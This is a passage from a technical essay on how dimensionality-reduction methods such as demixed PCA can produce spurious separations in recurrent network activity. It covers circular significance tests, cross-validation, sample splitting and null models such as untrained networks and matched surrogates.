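| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | T − 1 | 19 | 12% |
| Stimulus | ST − T | 60 | 38% |
| Decision | QT − T | 20 | 13% |
| Interaction | SQT − ST − QT + T | 60 | 38% |

A pie chart of this table of random numbers would make it look as if the stimulus accounted for over a third of a network's activity and the decision for about an eighth. On each stimulus component, the eight condition curves would overlap in four pairs, one per stimulus, and show no effect of the decision. Kobak and colleagues subtract a noise estimate from each slice of their pie charts, but they calculate it from the variation between trials. A noise-free network has no such variation, so the correction does nothing.

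A single pure axis, one that contains only stimulus variance, requires even fewer units. It has to cancel the 19 + 20 + 60 = 99 independent patterns of the other marginalisations, and 100 units are enough for that. LDA would pick such an axis because the ratio it maximises would be infinite, but dPCA might not, because the axis could hold very little variance.

Smooth activity also reduces the number of units needed. If every unit's time course is a blend of the same five smooth curves, then five numbers per condition describe it, and about 8 × 5 = 40 units can demix the whole table. Counting time steps therefore makes spurious separation seem less likely than it is, because neighbouring steps may be nearly identical.

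Exact demixing is not guaranteed in every published analysis. Langdon and Engel's network has 50 units and 72 conditions, so there is no guarantee however smooth the activity is. Kobak and colleagues analysed vibration data from 832 neurons under 12 conditions, sampled 100 times a second. The three-second delay alone gives 3,600 points, although smoothing makes the effective number much smaller. Real neurons are also noisy, and the fit included an estimate of that noise. The risk is greatest in large, noise-free networks with a handful of conditions, a common setup in RNN studies.

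### What weakens the effect

**Correlated units.** Correlations between measurements reduce the false separation in between-group PCA, because the data have fewer effective dimensions in which chance differences can add up. Cardini and colleagues tested this with simulated data that copied the correlations in real bones. It took 10 principal components to capture 90 per cent of the variance in marmot jaws and 56 in vervet monkey skulls, and the false groups overlapped more in the marmot data. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, a 2022 review, gives an example with real measurements. When 100 females were split into two arbitrary halves, the halves still separated slightly in a between-group PCA, but they separated less when the analysis used only the first four principal components.

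Correlations protect dPCA much less. Suppose we replace each of the 256 units of random numbers with a different blend of all 256, so that a few patterns dominate the variance. As long as the blending is reversible, the rows of the table can still produce exactly the same lists as before, so exact demixing is still possible. Least squares without a penalty can use any pattern that exists, however small. In Langdon and Engel's network, eight components held nearly all the variance, but an unpenalised decoder could use the other 42 just as freely.

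Methods that stay with the high-variance directions are less likely to mislead. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) compares three ways of choosing a plane in a trained 64-unit RNN. It scores each plane by how steeply the network's response to a cue varied with the network's position in the plane just before the cue. The paper's preferred method scored 0.268, higher than any of 1,000 random planes, but PCA scored 0.254 and jPCA, a method for finding rotations, scored 0.255. The paper's explanation for the similar scores is that a network trained on a simple task is probably low-dimensional, so different methods find the same plane.

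A ridge penalty keeps the decoder from using directions whose total squared activity is well below μ. Kobak and colleagues write μ = (λ‖X‖)², so λ² is the penalty as a fraction of the total variance. They chose values of λ between 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.8 × 10⁻⁶, which affect only directions with less than about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the variance. That was fine for their recordings, where the noise term provided most of the protection, but the same setting would offer almost none in a noise-free network.

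Cross-validation can't choose the penalty in such a network either. A held-out trial is an exact copy of the training trials, so the error on it is smallest with no penalty. The procedure needs repeats that differ. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) uses it on language-model embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. Its two kinds of narrative and ten time bins give only 20 average points, far fewer than the usual number of embedding dimensions, but the narratives came from different people and so varied naturally.

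Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every unit in simulation makes C equal to σ²I, which has the same effect on the fit as a ridge penalty of mσ². A sensible way to set the penalty is therefore to decide how much noise a decoder should tolerate. If we don't trust any decoder that would fail when each unit's activity is off by 5 per cent of its standard deviation, then λ should be about 0.003 in a 256-unit network, which is three times the largest value that Kobak and colleagues tried.

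Noise injected while the network runs is more informative than noise added to the recording afterwards, because the network's dynamics then amplify some disturbances and suppress others. The fit has to include the noise in either case, because a fit that uses only trial averages, with no estimate of the noise around them, treats a noisy network as noise-free. aind-ephys-utils, a current toolbox for neural recordings, averages over trials by default when it runs dPCA.

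A modest penalty or modest noise would not prevent the false separation in the example with 256 units of random numbers. If each number has variance 1, the 5 per cent rule gives μ = 0.4, which is small compared with the total squared activity of about 11 along even the weakest direction in the table. A much heavier penalty only moves the result towards PCA of the stimulus marginalisation, whose first axis would still have about 85 per cent "stimulus" variance on these random numbers. Penalties protect against decoders that exploit tiny differences, but not against false separation when activity is random in many dimensions at once.

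Running four times as many trials in a noisy network halves the chance differences between averages, and simulated trials take little compute. Repeating a trial adds nothing if the network is noise-free, but adding new conditions does help. Using 16 stimuli instead of 4 in the example would give 640 points, too many for 256 units to fit exactly if the activity really varied independently across the points.

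### Warning signs

Very large decoder weights are a sign that the projection depends on a delicate cancellation. Suppose that two units carry a stimulus signal s and a decision signal c, each with variance 1, in almost the same mixture:

x₁ = s + c
x₂ = s + 1.01c

The combination 101x₁ − 100x₂ equals s exactly, so the demixing is perfect. But if each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise in the projection has a standard deviation of 1.42, which is larger than the signal. In dPCA's scaling, this decoder is about 200 times as long as its encoder. If the fit included noise, dPCA would largely stop relying on the tiny difference between the units, and the plot would show a mixture of stimulus and decision.

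Small weights do not rule out an artefact. The 256-unit example has many more units than necessary, so the fit can combine small contributions from many of them, and the leading stimulus decoder would be at most about seven times as long as its encoder. The variance explained by individual components is a better clue in that case. The stimulus marginalisation holds 38 per cent of the variance of the random numbers, but that variance is spread over 60 components, and the largest explains only about 1.3 per cent of the total. A low figure is a reason to suspect an artefact but does not prove one, since Hawes and Nolan's agents depended heavily on a component that explained 4.1 per cent.

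Axes fitted to noise also change when the researcher refits them to new data, as the turning triangles in Bookstein's repeats illustrate. Encoder axes are the best ones to compare, because very different decoders can read out the same real signal when units are correlated. The comparison should also cover the whole plane or subspace, since two components with similar variances can swap or rotate within a stable plane. For scale, two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06.

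In a noise-free network, the refit needs new conditions, because running the same conditions again would return the same axes, however arbitrary they were. For example, a researcher could fit the axes on half of the motion coherences and refit them on the other half.

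## Why ordinary significance tests fail on projected activity

A researcher who sees two conditions separate in a projection may check the gap with a t test. The test assumes the researcher chose the axis before seeing the trials. Demixed PCA (dPCA) and other supervised methods use the labels of those same trials to choose the axis, so the test can give a highly significant result even when the conditions do not differ.

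### Double dipping

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this problem circular analysis, or double dipping, which means using the same data to select something and then to test it. The paper is mainly about selecting brain regions or neurons, but it notes that weighting is a continuous form of selection. A projection axis is a list of weights, so fitting one to the labels is also selection.

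"Circular analysis in systems neuroscience: the dangers of double dipping" examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42 per cent of them. A paper's main claim may not depend on the circular result, so the study did not conclude that all the papers with circular analyses were wrong.

One of their demonstrations shows that splitting the data does not help if the test data have already been used to choose what to analyse. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to select voxels (the small volumes a brain scanner measures) whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the type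 of object and the judgement task with over 90 per cent accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75 per cent for the type of object.

The equivalent mistake with a recurrent neural network (RNN) is to fit dPCA to all the trials and then cross-validate a classifier on the projected activity. Cross-validation keeps the test trials out of the classifier's training, but dPCA has already used their labels to choose the axes.

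### Two identical conditions

We can calculate how badly the t test fails in a simple case. Suppose we run n trials in each of two identical conditions and record N units at one time step. Each unit's activity is an independent random number with variance 1.

1. Subtract one condition's average from the other's to get a list d of N differences. Each has variance 2/n, so the squared length of d is about 2N/n.
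2. Project every trial onto the direction of d. The gap between the projected averages is the length of d, about √(2N/n).
3. Within each condition, the projected trials have a standard deviation of about 1. The visible separation is therefore about √(2N/n) standard deviations.
4. The t statistic divides the gap by its supposed standard error, √(2/n). The result is √(2N/n) / √(2/n) = √N.

The number of trials cancels out of the t statistic. With 256 units and 100 trials per condition, the gap is about 2.3 standard deviations. With 10,000 trials it shrinks to 0.23, which would be hard to see in a plot of single trials. But t is about 16 in both cases, which with many trials corresponds to a p-value of around 10⁻⁵⁷.

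Even small networks have this problem. With many trials, t² follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom, but the test assumes one. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, the false positive rate is 15 per cent with two units, 43 per cent with four and 95 per cent with ten.

The inflated statistic also makes real effects hard to detect. If the conditions do differ, and a test along the correct axis would give t = 5, the circular t² with 256 units would be about 256 + 25. The circular t would then rise only from 16 to 16.8, an increase close to the 0.7 or so that it varies by chance.

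### When the units are correlated

Units in a trained network usually share some of their noise. Let C be the covariance matrix of the trial-to-trial noise, and let tr(C) be its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the total variance. The squared length of d is now about 2tr(C)/n. Because d tends to point along noisy directions, the variance of the projected trials is about tr(C²)/tr(C). The same division as before gives

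t ≈ √(tr(C)² / tr(C²))

The quantity under the root, which replaces N, is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of C. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes it as a graded measure of dimensionality. It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one direction, and the full number of dimensions when they all have equal variance. If 256 units shared only eight equally strong noise patterns, the participation ratio would be 8 and the false t about 2.8. Large eigenvalues dominate the ratio, so if one direction held half the noise variance and the other 255 shared the rest equally, it would be only about 4.

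The estimated ratio is too low when there are few trials, as *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015) reports for recordings of neurons. For 256 independent units and 50 trials, the estimate would be about 42. A researcher relying on it would expect a false t of 6.5 and might mistake the actual value of 16 for evidence of a real difference. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) provides a corrected estimator, but running more trials may be easier with a simulated network.

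The participation ratio applies only when the axis is the difference between the averages. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) first rescales the activity so that the noise is equal in every direction, which removes the correlations. LDA therefore produces a false t of at least about √N, as long as the noise varies in all N dimensions. With two conditions, one time step and no ridge penalty, dPCA finds the same axis as LDA, so concentrating the noise in a few dimensions does not lower its false t either.

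### Correcting for the choice of axis

Double dipping does the most harm when there is little or no signal. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated an analyst who picks the largest of several noisy measurements and then calculates an ordinary 90 per cent confidence interval for it. The interval contained the true value in fewer than 1 per cent of the simulated data sets when there was no signal, and in 89 per cent when the signal was strong.

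One simple correction is sample splitting, which means fitting the axis on some trials and testing it on others. An ordinary t test is then valid, however freely the researcher explores the first set of trials. However, splitting reduces statistical power. In the 256-unit example with a real effect of t = 5, an axis fitted to n trials per condition has a cosine of only about 0.3 with the correct axis, so n fresh trials per condition would give a t of about 1.5. With ten times as many trials in both sets, t would be about 11. Simulating more trials is easy, so splitting is usually the best choice for an RNN.

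Conditional inference uses all the data for both selection and testing, but compares the result only with data sets that would have led to the same selection. In the null example, those are the data sets in which d points in the same direction. Among them, t is typically about 16, so a value of 16 is unremarkable. Other methods need their own derivation, which can take a lot of work. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) automates the derivation for ordinary array code, and *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends the approach to clusters found in a neural network's learned representations. However, conditional inference needs an exact selection rule, and a researcher who tried several labels and time windows before choosing a plot usually can't write one down. The confidence intervals can also be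 extremely wide when a small change in the data would have changed the selection.

A third option, data thinning, splits each observation in two. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for several types of random variable. For a normally distributed observation x with variance σ², draw e from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/4. Then x/2 + e and x/2 − e are independent. Both halves contain every condition, which is convenient for dPCA. This could help someone who has only one saved run per condition and cannot rerun the network.

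Thinning requires knowing σ², or the whole covariance matrix if the units are correlated. If the researcher uses too small a variance, the halves share some noise, and the test becomes circular again. A noise-free network has no noise to divide, so its two halves would contain the same activity, with artificial noise added to one and subtracted from the other.

### A test that refits everything

Kobak and colleagues tested their dPCA components by classifying held-out trials. For a stimulus component, the procedure is:

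1. Hold out one random trial per neuron in each condition. Average the remaining trials and fit dPCA to the averages.
2. Find the component's average value for each stimulus at each time point.
3. Project the held-out trials onto the decoder axis. At each time point, assign each trial to the stimulus with the nearest average, and record the proportion of correct assignments.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a hundred times with different held-out trials, and average the accuracy.
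5. Shuffle the trials among the conditions, keeping the number in each condition the same, and repeat steps 1 to 4. Do this for 100 shuffles.
6. Mark the component as significant wherever its real accuracy is higher than in all 100 shuffles for at least ten consecutive time bins.

This requires about 10,000 dPCA fits and took around eight hours on a six-core computer for each of the larger data sets. Kobak and colleagues omitted components with no significant period from their plots.

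Refitting the axes after each shuffle is essential. If we instead fit the axis once, project the trials, and then shuffle the labels of the projected values, the permutation test is as misleading as the t test. In the null example with 256 units, the shuffled t statistics would mostly fall between −2 and 2, while the original would still be 16. If we refit the axis for every shuffle, each axis is fitted to the shuffled labels and also gives a t of about 16, so the original value is not unusual.

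*Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2013) proposes a test called DiProPerm for checking whether visible differences in a projection are significant. According to *diproperm* (2020), a paper on a software package for the test, the researcher finds a direction that separates two groups, projects the data onto it, and permutes the labels. The test corrects for the choice of direction only if the researcher finds a new direction after each permutation.

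Kobak and colleagues shuffled each neuron's trials separately because they had recorded most neurons in different sessions. For an RNN, shuffling whole trials is better, because keeping all units and time steps together gives the shuffled data the same correlations as the real data.

The ten-bin rule is also less strict than it looks. If the labels have no effect, the real accuracy beats all 100 shuffles in a given bin about 1 per cent of the time. Ten such bins in a row would be very unlikely if the bins were independent, but they were only 10 milliseconds apart, and Kobak and colleagues had smoothed the activity with a Gaussian filter 50 milliseconds wide (one standard deviation). Applied to pure noise, that filter produces a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring bins and 0.44 between the first and last of ten. The rule removes brief blips, but it doesn't set a known error rate for the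 whole trial. To get one, we could treat each shuffle in turn as the real data, record its longest significant run, and check whether the real run is longer than 95 per cent of those.

The test for interaction components has another weakness. Kobak and colleagues used these components to classify all the conditions, such as the 12 combinations of stimulus and decision in the vibration task. If an interaction component still contained some stimulus information, that information alone could raise the classification accuracy above chance.

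### Cross-validating the plot

A significance test does not correct the plot. In *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, Cardini and Polly (2020) tried to fix the plot for between-group PCA, which draws identical groups as separate clusters. They left out one specimen at a time, found the axes from the group averages of the others, and used those axes to place the omitted specimen. The same procedure for an RNN would place each trial using axes fitted to the other trials.

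The method was tested on three groups of 40 simulated specimens with up to 720 measurements. With 720 independent measurements and no real differences between the groups, group membership appeared to explain more than 75 per cent of the variance in the ordinary plot. In the cross-validated plot, it explained close to none, and the false clusters largely disappeared.

Ordinary significance tests are still unreliable on cross-validated between-group PCA scores. When the groups didn't differ, a permutation test on these scores gave false positives about 15 to 25 per cent of the time. The same test on the full set of measurements gave them at the correct rate of about 5 per cent. On ordinary between-group PCA scores, nearly every test gave a false positive once there were 60 or more measurements.

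The scores are not independent, because every trial helps to set the axes onto which the others are projected. For two identical groups with many independent measurements, the gap between the cross-validated averages has a standard deviation of about 2/√n, while a t test assumes √(2/n). The real spread is therefore √2 times what the test assumes, which gives a false positive rate of about 17 per cent. Repeating the whole cross-validation on shuffled labels, as Kobak and colleagues do, avoids this problem because the shuffled scores have the same dependence. With an RNN, we can also run a separate set of test trials.

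Cross-validation does not fully correct the arrangement of the groups either. Cardini and Polly simulated three groups whose true averages were equally spaced along a straight line. The line appeared bent in the plots, and the distortion grew with the number of measurements. Cross-validation reduced the distortion but did not remove it, and correlated measurements made it worse. A curved arrangement of conditions could therefore be an artefact even when the conditions really differ.

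They recommend reporting a significance test and an effect size from the full data alongside the plot. *Overcoming the Spurious Groups Problem in Between-Group PCA* describes software that tests for group differences and cross-validates the analysis.

### What to hold out in a trained network

The right data to hold out depend on the claim:

| Claim | What to hold out |
| --- | --- |
| The conditions differ despite the network's noise | Trials with new random noise |
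| The difference does not depend on particular input signals | New inputs, such as different evidence streams or delays |
| The axis represents a variable in general | Whole conditions |
| Networks trained on this task share the structure | Whole networks |

Held-out trials from a noise-free network are exact copies of training trials, so they provide no independent test. In the earlier example, where 256 units carried random numbers and demixing was perfect, every stimulus component would classify these copies with 100 per cent accuracy. Shuffled labels would give accuracy near chance, so meaningless components would pass Kobak and colleagues' test. To test whether a difference survives noise, we have to run the network with noise, preferably of the same kind and strength as in training.

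We can still test a noise-free network on inputs not used in the fit. In the motion and colour task, we could fit the axes with four of the six motion coherences and project the other two. If the axis follows motion strength, the new curves should fall at the right places among the old ones. We could also fit a decision axis with half the stimuli and test whether it separates decisions for the other half, which it would not do in the random-number example. Predicting a coherence between two very similar ones is an easy test, so holding out the extremes or a whole context is more informative.

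Time steps from the same trial should stay together when the data are split into training and test sets. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) notes that splitting a time series does not give independent parts. If we train on odd time steps and test on even ones, nearly every test point has an almost identical neighbour in the training set. Counting time steps as separate samples also exaggerates the evidence. Langdon and Engel's units keep 80 per cent of their activity from one step to the next. Even without recurrent connections, this would give the noise in neighbouring steps a correlation of 0.8, so 75 steps would provide only about as much evidence as eight independent ones. Treating all 75 as independent would make a t value about three times too large. The safest approach is to split by whole trials, resetting the network between them, and to reduce each trial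 to one number before testing.

**Number of trials.** With enough trials, a valid test can detect differences that are too small to matter. Suppose two conditions differ by 0.01 standard deviations along an axis fixed in advance. The t-statistic is about 2 with 80,000 trials per condition and about 7 with a million, but the best cut-off along the axis would classify only 50.2 per cent of trials correctly. Different inputs will nearly always produce slightly different activity in an RNN, so we know before testing that the difference is unlikely to be exactly zero. The size of the difference on held-out trials is more useful than its p-value.

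For a claim about RNNs trained on a task, the sample size is the number of independently trained networks, not the number of trials. Another random start might produce a different solution, and we can't learn how different from more trials of the first network. Unit 12 in one network has no special relation to unit 12 in another, so we have to fit the axes separately in each. The final test then uses one number from each network, such as its held-out separation.

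A two-sided sign test needs at least six networks to reach p < 0.05. If the effect goes in the same direction in every network, the p-value is 0.0625 with five networks and 0.031 with six. Reporting the result for each network is also useful. A classifier's true accuracy can't normally be below chance, so a few networks with a strong effect can raise the average even if the rest have none. If researchers developed the analysis by looking at some of the networks, they should test it on the others.

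### What a valid p-value leaves open

A valid test showing that two conditions are separated does not show that the rest of the plot is accurate. In a simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a brain region responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to D. They found the region with a properly corrected test of A against D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The response to A appeared significantly stronger than the response to B, at the 5 per cent level, in 20 of 100 simulations. Similarly, a significant difference between leftward and rightward motion wouldn't show that the curves for intermediate coherences are in the right order or evenly spaced.

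A small p-value from a shuffle test may not even mean that the two groups' averages differ. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) distinguishes the hypothesis that two groups have the same distribution, which DiProPerm tests, from the weaker hypothesis that they have the same average. If a network's activity were noisier in one condition, the first hypothesis would be false, but the second could still be true.

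Shuffling labels also sets a low bar, because it tests the data only against the null hypothesis that the conditions have no effect on activity. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* criticises a broader form of circularity, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery because they never test their idea against a model that includes what is already known. It estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. For an RNN, one known fact is that the inputs differ between conditions. An untrained network given these inputs could pass every test in this section, and so could a trained network whose output did not depend on how they differ.

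## Structure that exists before training or in any smooth signal

A separation between conditions can pass every test on held-out trials without being a result of training. Even when all the weights of a recurrent neural network (RNN) are random, different inputs push its state to different places, and the feedback connections preserve a trace of recent inputs. Slowly changing activity also tends to form neat curves in a projection, whatever the network is computing.

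### What an untrained network separates

When a network with random weights receives inputs from the motion and colour task, two trials that differ only in motion coherence start to diverge on the first step of evidence, because the input weights U turn different inputs into different changes in the state. If few units switch between silent and active, the network responds almost linearly, and the divergence is proportional to the difference in coherence. After averaging over noise, the states for the six coherences fall in order along a direction that depends on U and W. The plot shows an orderly fan of motion curves, which in a trained network could be mistaken for a learned representation of motion.

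The context cue also leaves a trace. In Langdon and Engel's network, the evidence arrives five steps after the cue ends. Each unit carries over 80 per cent of its activity at every step, so even without recurrent connections, 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent of the cue's effect would remain when the evidence arrives. By the end of the trial, 45 steps later, only about one part in 70,000 would remain. A strong context component when the evidence arrives therefore does little to show that the network has learned a memory. A component that lasts until the end of the trial is better support, although random recurrent weights can also slow the decay.

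Even a "choice" axis can appear before training. An untrained network's own choices are meaningless, so a researcher would have to label its trials by the correct answer. An axis that follows only motion agrees with the correct answer on 75 per cent of trials, because it always agrees when the cue is "motion" and agrees half the time when the cue is "colour". Average activity will therefore differ between trials whose correct answer is "left" and those whose correct answer is "right", although the network has not used the cue to select anything.

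### Clusters without learning

Researchers ran into this problem in the early 1990s, when they trained RNNs to predict the next symbol in strings from simple grammars. The networks' states formed clusters, and some researchers interpreted each cluster as one state of a finite-state machine that the network had learned. (A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them when it reads a symbol.)

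Kolen, in *Fool's Gold* (1993), described two ways in which a finite-state machine extracted from a recurrent network can be an illusion. One is that nearby network states may not behave alike. Kolen started a three-unit network from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps, the points fell on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. In a finite-state machine, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs, so the initial cluster did not count as a single state.

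The other problem is that the observer's categories can determine what kind of machine a system appears to be. Kolen imagined dots moving around a circle, each at its own constant speed. An observer who records only whether a dot is on the left or the right gets sequences that fit a context-free grammar. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the sequences need a more complex, context-sensitive grammar, although the dots move as before. The choice of labels in demixed PCA (dPCA) has a similar effect. In the two-squares task, it turned a stimulus component into an interaction.

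*The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) then showed that the clusters themselves do not require learning. Earlier researchers had trained an RNN on the Reber grammar and credited the training for the clusters, although they had also published a diagram showing clusters before training. Kolen built a network with two state units and random weights and, without training it, fed it every valid string of up to eight symbols. Its states clustered by the last two symbols received, which determine the current state of the Reber grammar, so the clusters matched the grammar.

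Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain why this happens in networks with small random weights. Suppose two copies of a network start in different states and receive the same input. If each step multiplies the distance between them by at most C, and C is less than 1, the network is contracting. For N units with activity between 0 and 1, the largest possible distance is √N, so after k shared inputs

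distance ≤ Cᵏ√N

In the experiments, the networks had 16 units and initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. A random 16 × 16 matrix of such weights typically stretches a vector by at most about 2.3 times, and the units' S-shaped response function has a slope of at most 1/4, so each shared input multiplies the distance between two states by at most C, which is about 0.58. Two histories that share their last ten inputs therefore lead to states no more than about 0.02 apart, out of a possible 4. Histories that differ in the latest input lead to states that are further apart, because the last step shifts them differently. The states are therefore sorted by the most recent input, then by the one before it, and so on.

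Kolen concluded that cluster analysis gave no useful insight into how these networks process information. Tiňo and colleagues partly disagree, arguing that the clusters are meaningful even before training because recent history often helps to predict what comes next. They credit Christiansen and Chater with naming the effect "architectural bias" after the two used discriminant analysis, itself a supervised projection, to find useful structure in untrained networks.

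### Curves that come from smoothness

Smooth activity produces regular patterns even without a network. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's demonstration that applying PCA to smooth signals that occur at different times produces principal components that oscillate, even if the signals do not.

Suppose every unit produces one bump of activity and the bumps are spread over the trial. The correlation between the activity at two moments then depends mainly on the time between them. The eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are close to sine and cosine waves, and the slowest waves account for the most variance because the signals are smooth. Plotting one wave against another gives an arc or a loop, which is easy to mistake for a cycle in the computation.

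Small differences in timing have a related effect. If a unit's response is a copy of f(t) that arrives slightly early, by a time τ, it is approximately

f(t + τ) ≈ f(t) + τf′(t) + ½τ²f″(t)

A population of units with different values of τ therefore contains f, its slope and its curvature as separate patterns. In the vibration task, Kobak and colleagues found that the decision components resembled derivatives of one another, and they suggest that slight timing differences between neurons are the likely cause. Three decision components may thus reflect a single decision signal that reaches different neurons at slightly different times.

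Random drift can look just as orderly. The blog post *The purposeful drunkard* plots random walks, in which each point equals the previous one plus random noise, on their first two principal components. A walk in five dimensions looks random, but in 500 dimensions the path becomes a smooth curve that moves steadily along the first component while going down and then up along the second. This happens because random steps in many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so the shape of the plot hardly depends on which steps the walk took. Over T steps, component k approaches the curve cos(πkt/T) and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second.

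The post's author had been misled by such curves while studying a sampling algorithm that takes random steps. The algorithm appeared unbiased on every large-scale measure, but its principal components traced a definite shape, so the author and a colleague concluded that it must be biased in some hidden direction. A commenter on the post warns against the opposite mistake, because when a process does develop in stages, the turning point of the second component can line up with the middle of that development.

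Supervised methods can make random drift look like evidence about a task variable. Suppose two conditions start from the same state and drift apart through independent random steps in many dimensions. The leading component of the stimulus marginalisation follows sin(πt/2T), a quarter of a sine wave, and accounts for 8/π² ≈ 81 per cent of that marginalisation's variance. With enough units and no noise term in the fit, dPCA recovers this component exactly. The plotted curves for the two conditions start together, separate smoothly and level off, much as they would if the network were accumulating evidence.

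Fresh noise would expose this example, because the conditions would drift apart in a different direction each time, but it would not expose smooth patterns from the inputs or the units' slow response, because those repeat on every trial.

### What each null model tests

A null model is a dataset or network built to lack the claimed structure while keeping simpler properties. The right one depends on which simpler explanation the researcher wants to rule out.

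| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels, with the axes refitted | The trials and their correlations across units and time | The link between trials and conditions |
| Shuffled time steps, with the axes refitted | The set of states in each trial | Their order, and therefore smoothness |
| Untrained network | The inputs, the architecture and the starting weights | Whatever training changed |
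| Network trained on scrambled targets | The inputs, the architecture and the training procedure | The task's rule for turning inputs into outputs |
| Surrogate data with matched means and covariances | Correlations across time, across units and across conditions | Any more specific coordination among the three |
| Random planes | All the trained network's activity | The method's choice of axes |

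**Scrambled targets.** Unlike a trained network, an untrained one has not learned the task, and its weights have not changed at all. Training a second network on the same inputs with the wrong answers separates these two differences. For the motion and colour task, a researcher could assign each of the 72 conditions a random answer and keep it fixed throughout training. Drawing a new random answer on every trial works less well, because the network can then do no better than give the same output every time, and its recurrent weights may hardly change.

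A random assignment may also be harder to learn than the real task, so it could change the weights more. Another option is to train the second network on a different simple rule, such as always reporting motion. That rule doesn't require suppressing motion after the colour cue, so if the network shows the same suppression, the real task's rule is probably not the cause.

**Matched surrogates.** Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) introduced a way to generate surrogate data that keep the means and covariances of the original data but are otherwise as random as possible. Keeping the covariance across time makes the surrogates as smooth as the real data. The covariance across units preserves which units tend to be active together, and the covariance across conditions preserves which conditions resemble one another. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applies the method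 to recordings from people with paralysis and presents it as a test of whether a pattern is surprising given these simpler features.

Rotation is an example of what the surrogates lose. In a real rotation, one pattern of activity across units turns into a particular second pattern in every condition. The surrogates keep both patterns and the overall smoothness, but not the rule that the first leads to the second. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* tests for rotation in motor cortex by applying jPCA to 1,000 surrogate data sets. The rotations in the neural recordings were significant with all the neurons, but not with a smaller sample that matched the number of muscle or movement signals. A non-significant result can therefore mean that the sample had too few units.

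*Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses the surrogates to test a fitted model instead of a projection. A recurrent network model fitted the responses after a sound ends better than it fitted the surrogates, so the model captured more than the basic correlations.

Matched surrogates are a poor test of whether conditions separate. They preserve the covariance across conditions, so conditions that differ in the real data will differ in the surrogates too. Label shuffles are the right null model for that question. The surrogates are useful for testing claims about how activity evolves.

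**Frequency-matched noise.** *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* applies dPCA to a simpler kind of surrogate. The paper describes a large component that follows the same course in every condition. To check that smoothness had not produced it, the researchers replaced each neuron's responses with random ones that had the same frequency content, 1,000 times for each of six data sets. No component of the random data had more than 18 per cent condition-independent variance, compared with up to 98 per cent in the real data.

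This is strong evidence that smoothness alone did not create the component in those recordings. The result may not hold for a noise-free RNN with more units than effective data points, because dPCA could demix the random responses perfectly. The test would have to be rerun on surrogates the same size as the network's data.

*Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* uses both null models, shuffled time and random planes. It introduces rotational component analysis (RCA), which searches for the plane with the strongest and most consistent rotation. The researchers shuffled the time points within each stretch of mouse and human brain recordings and fitted the plane again, and the rotation became much weaker and disorganised. The order of the states therefore matters, but smoothness could still explain the rotation, because shuffling destroys smoothness along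 with everything else that depends on order. Matched surrogates would be a harder test.

In the trained 64-unit RNN, the RCA plane predicted the response to a cue better than all 1,000 random planes, but only slightly better than PCA (0.268 against 0.254). Beating the random planes is weak evidence that rotation is especially useful here, because a random plane in 64 dimensions holds only about 3 per cent of the variance on average. A method that only finds the network's most active directions would therefore have a large advantage over random planes.

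The same comparison was more informative in mice. The RCA plane scored 0.151, near the top of the range for 2,000 random planes, while PCA scored 0.050. An ordinary method's score is therefore worth reporting alongside those of the random planes.

### A control that matched the network's actions

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a null model that behaves like the trained network. They trained recurrent agents to navigate mazes and play simple video games, and let each agent repeat the same level many times without resetting its memory. The agents' internal states settled into closed loops, one for each way of solving a level.

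The researchers then compared how the loops and the behaviours were arranged. They represented each loop by its average state and each behaviour by a map of the agent's path. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of axes along which two data sets correlate most strongly, gave correlations above 0.7 for all ten pairs they examined.

For the control, Li and colleagues took a trained maze agent's action sequences and generated a random state for each action, adjusted so that the readout would choose that action. They did this for 10,000 loops. The control produced the correct behaviour, but its correlations collapsed after the first three pairs. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment in the trained agents comes from learning and not simply from choosing the right actions.

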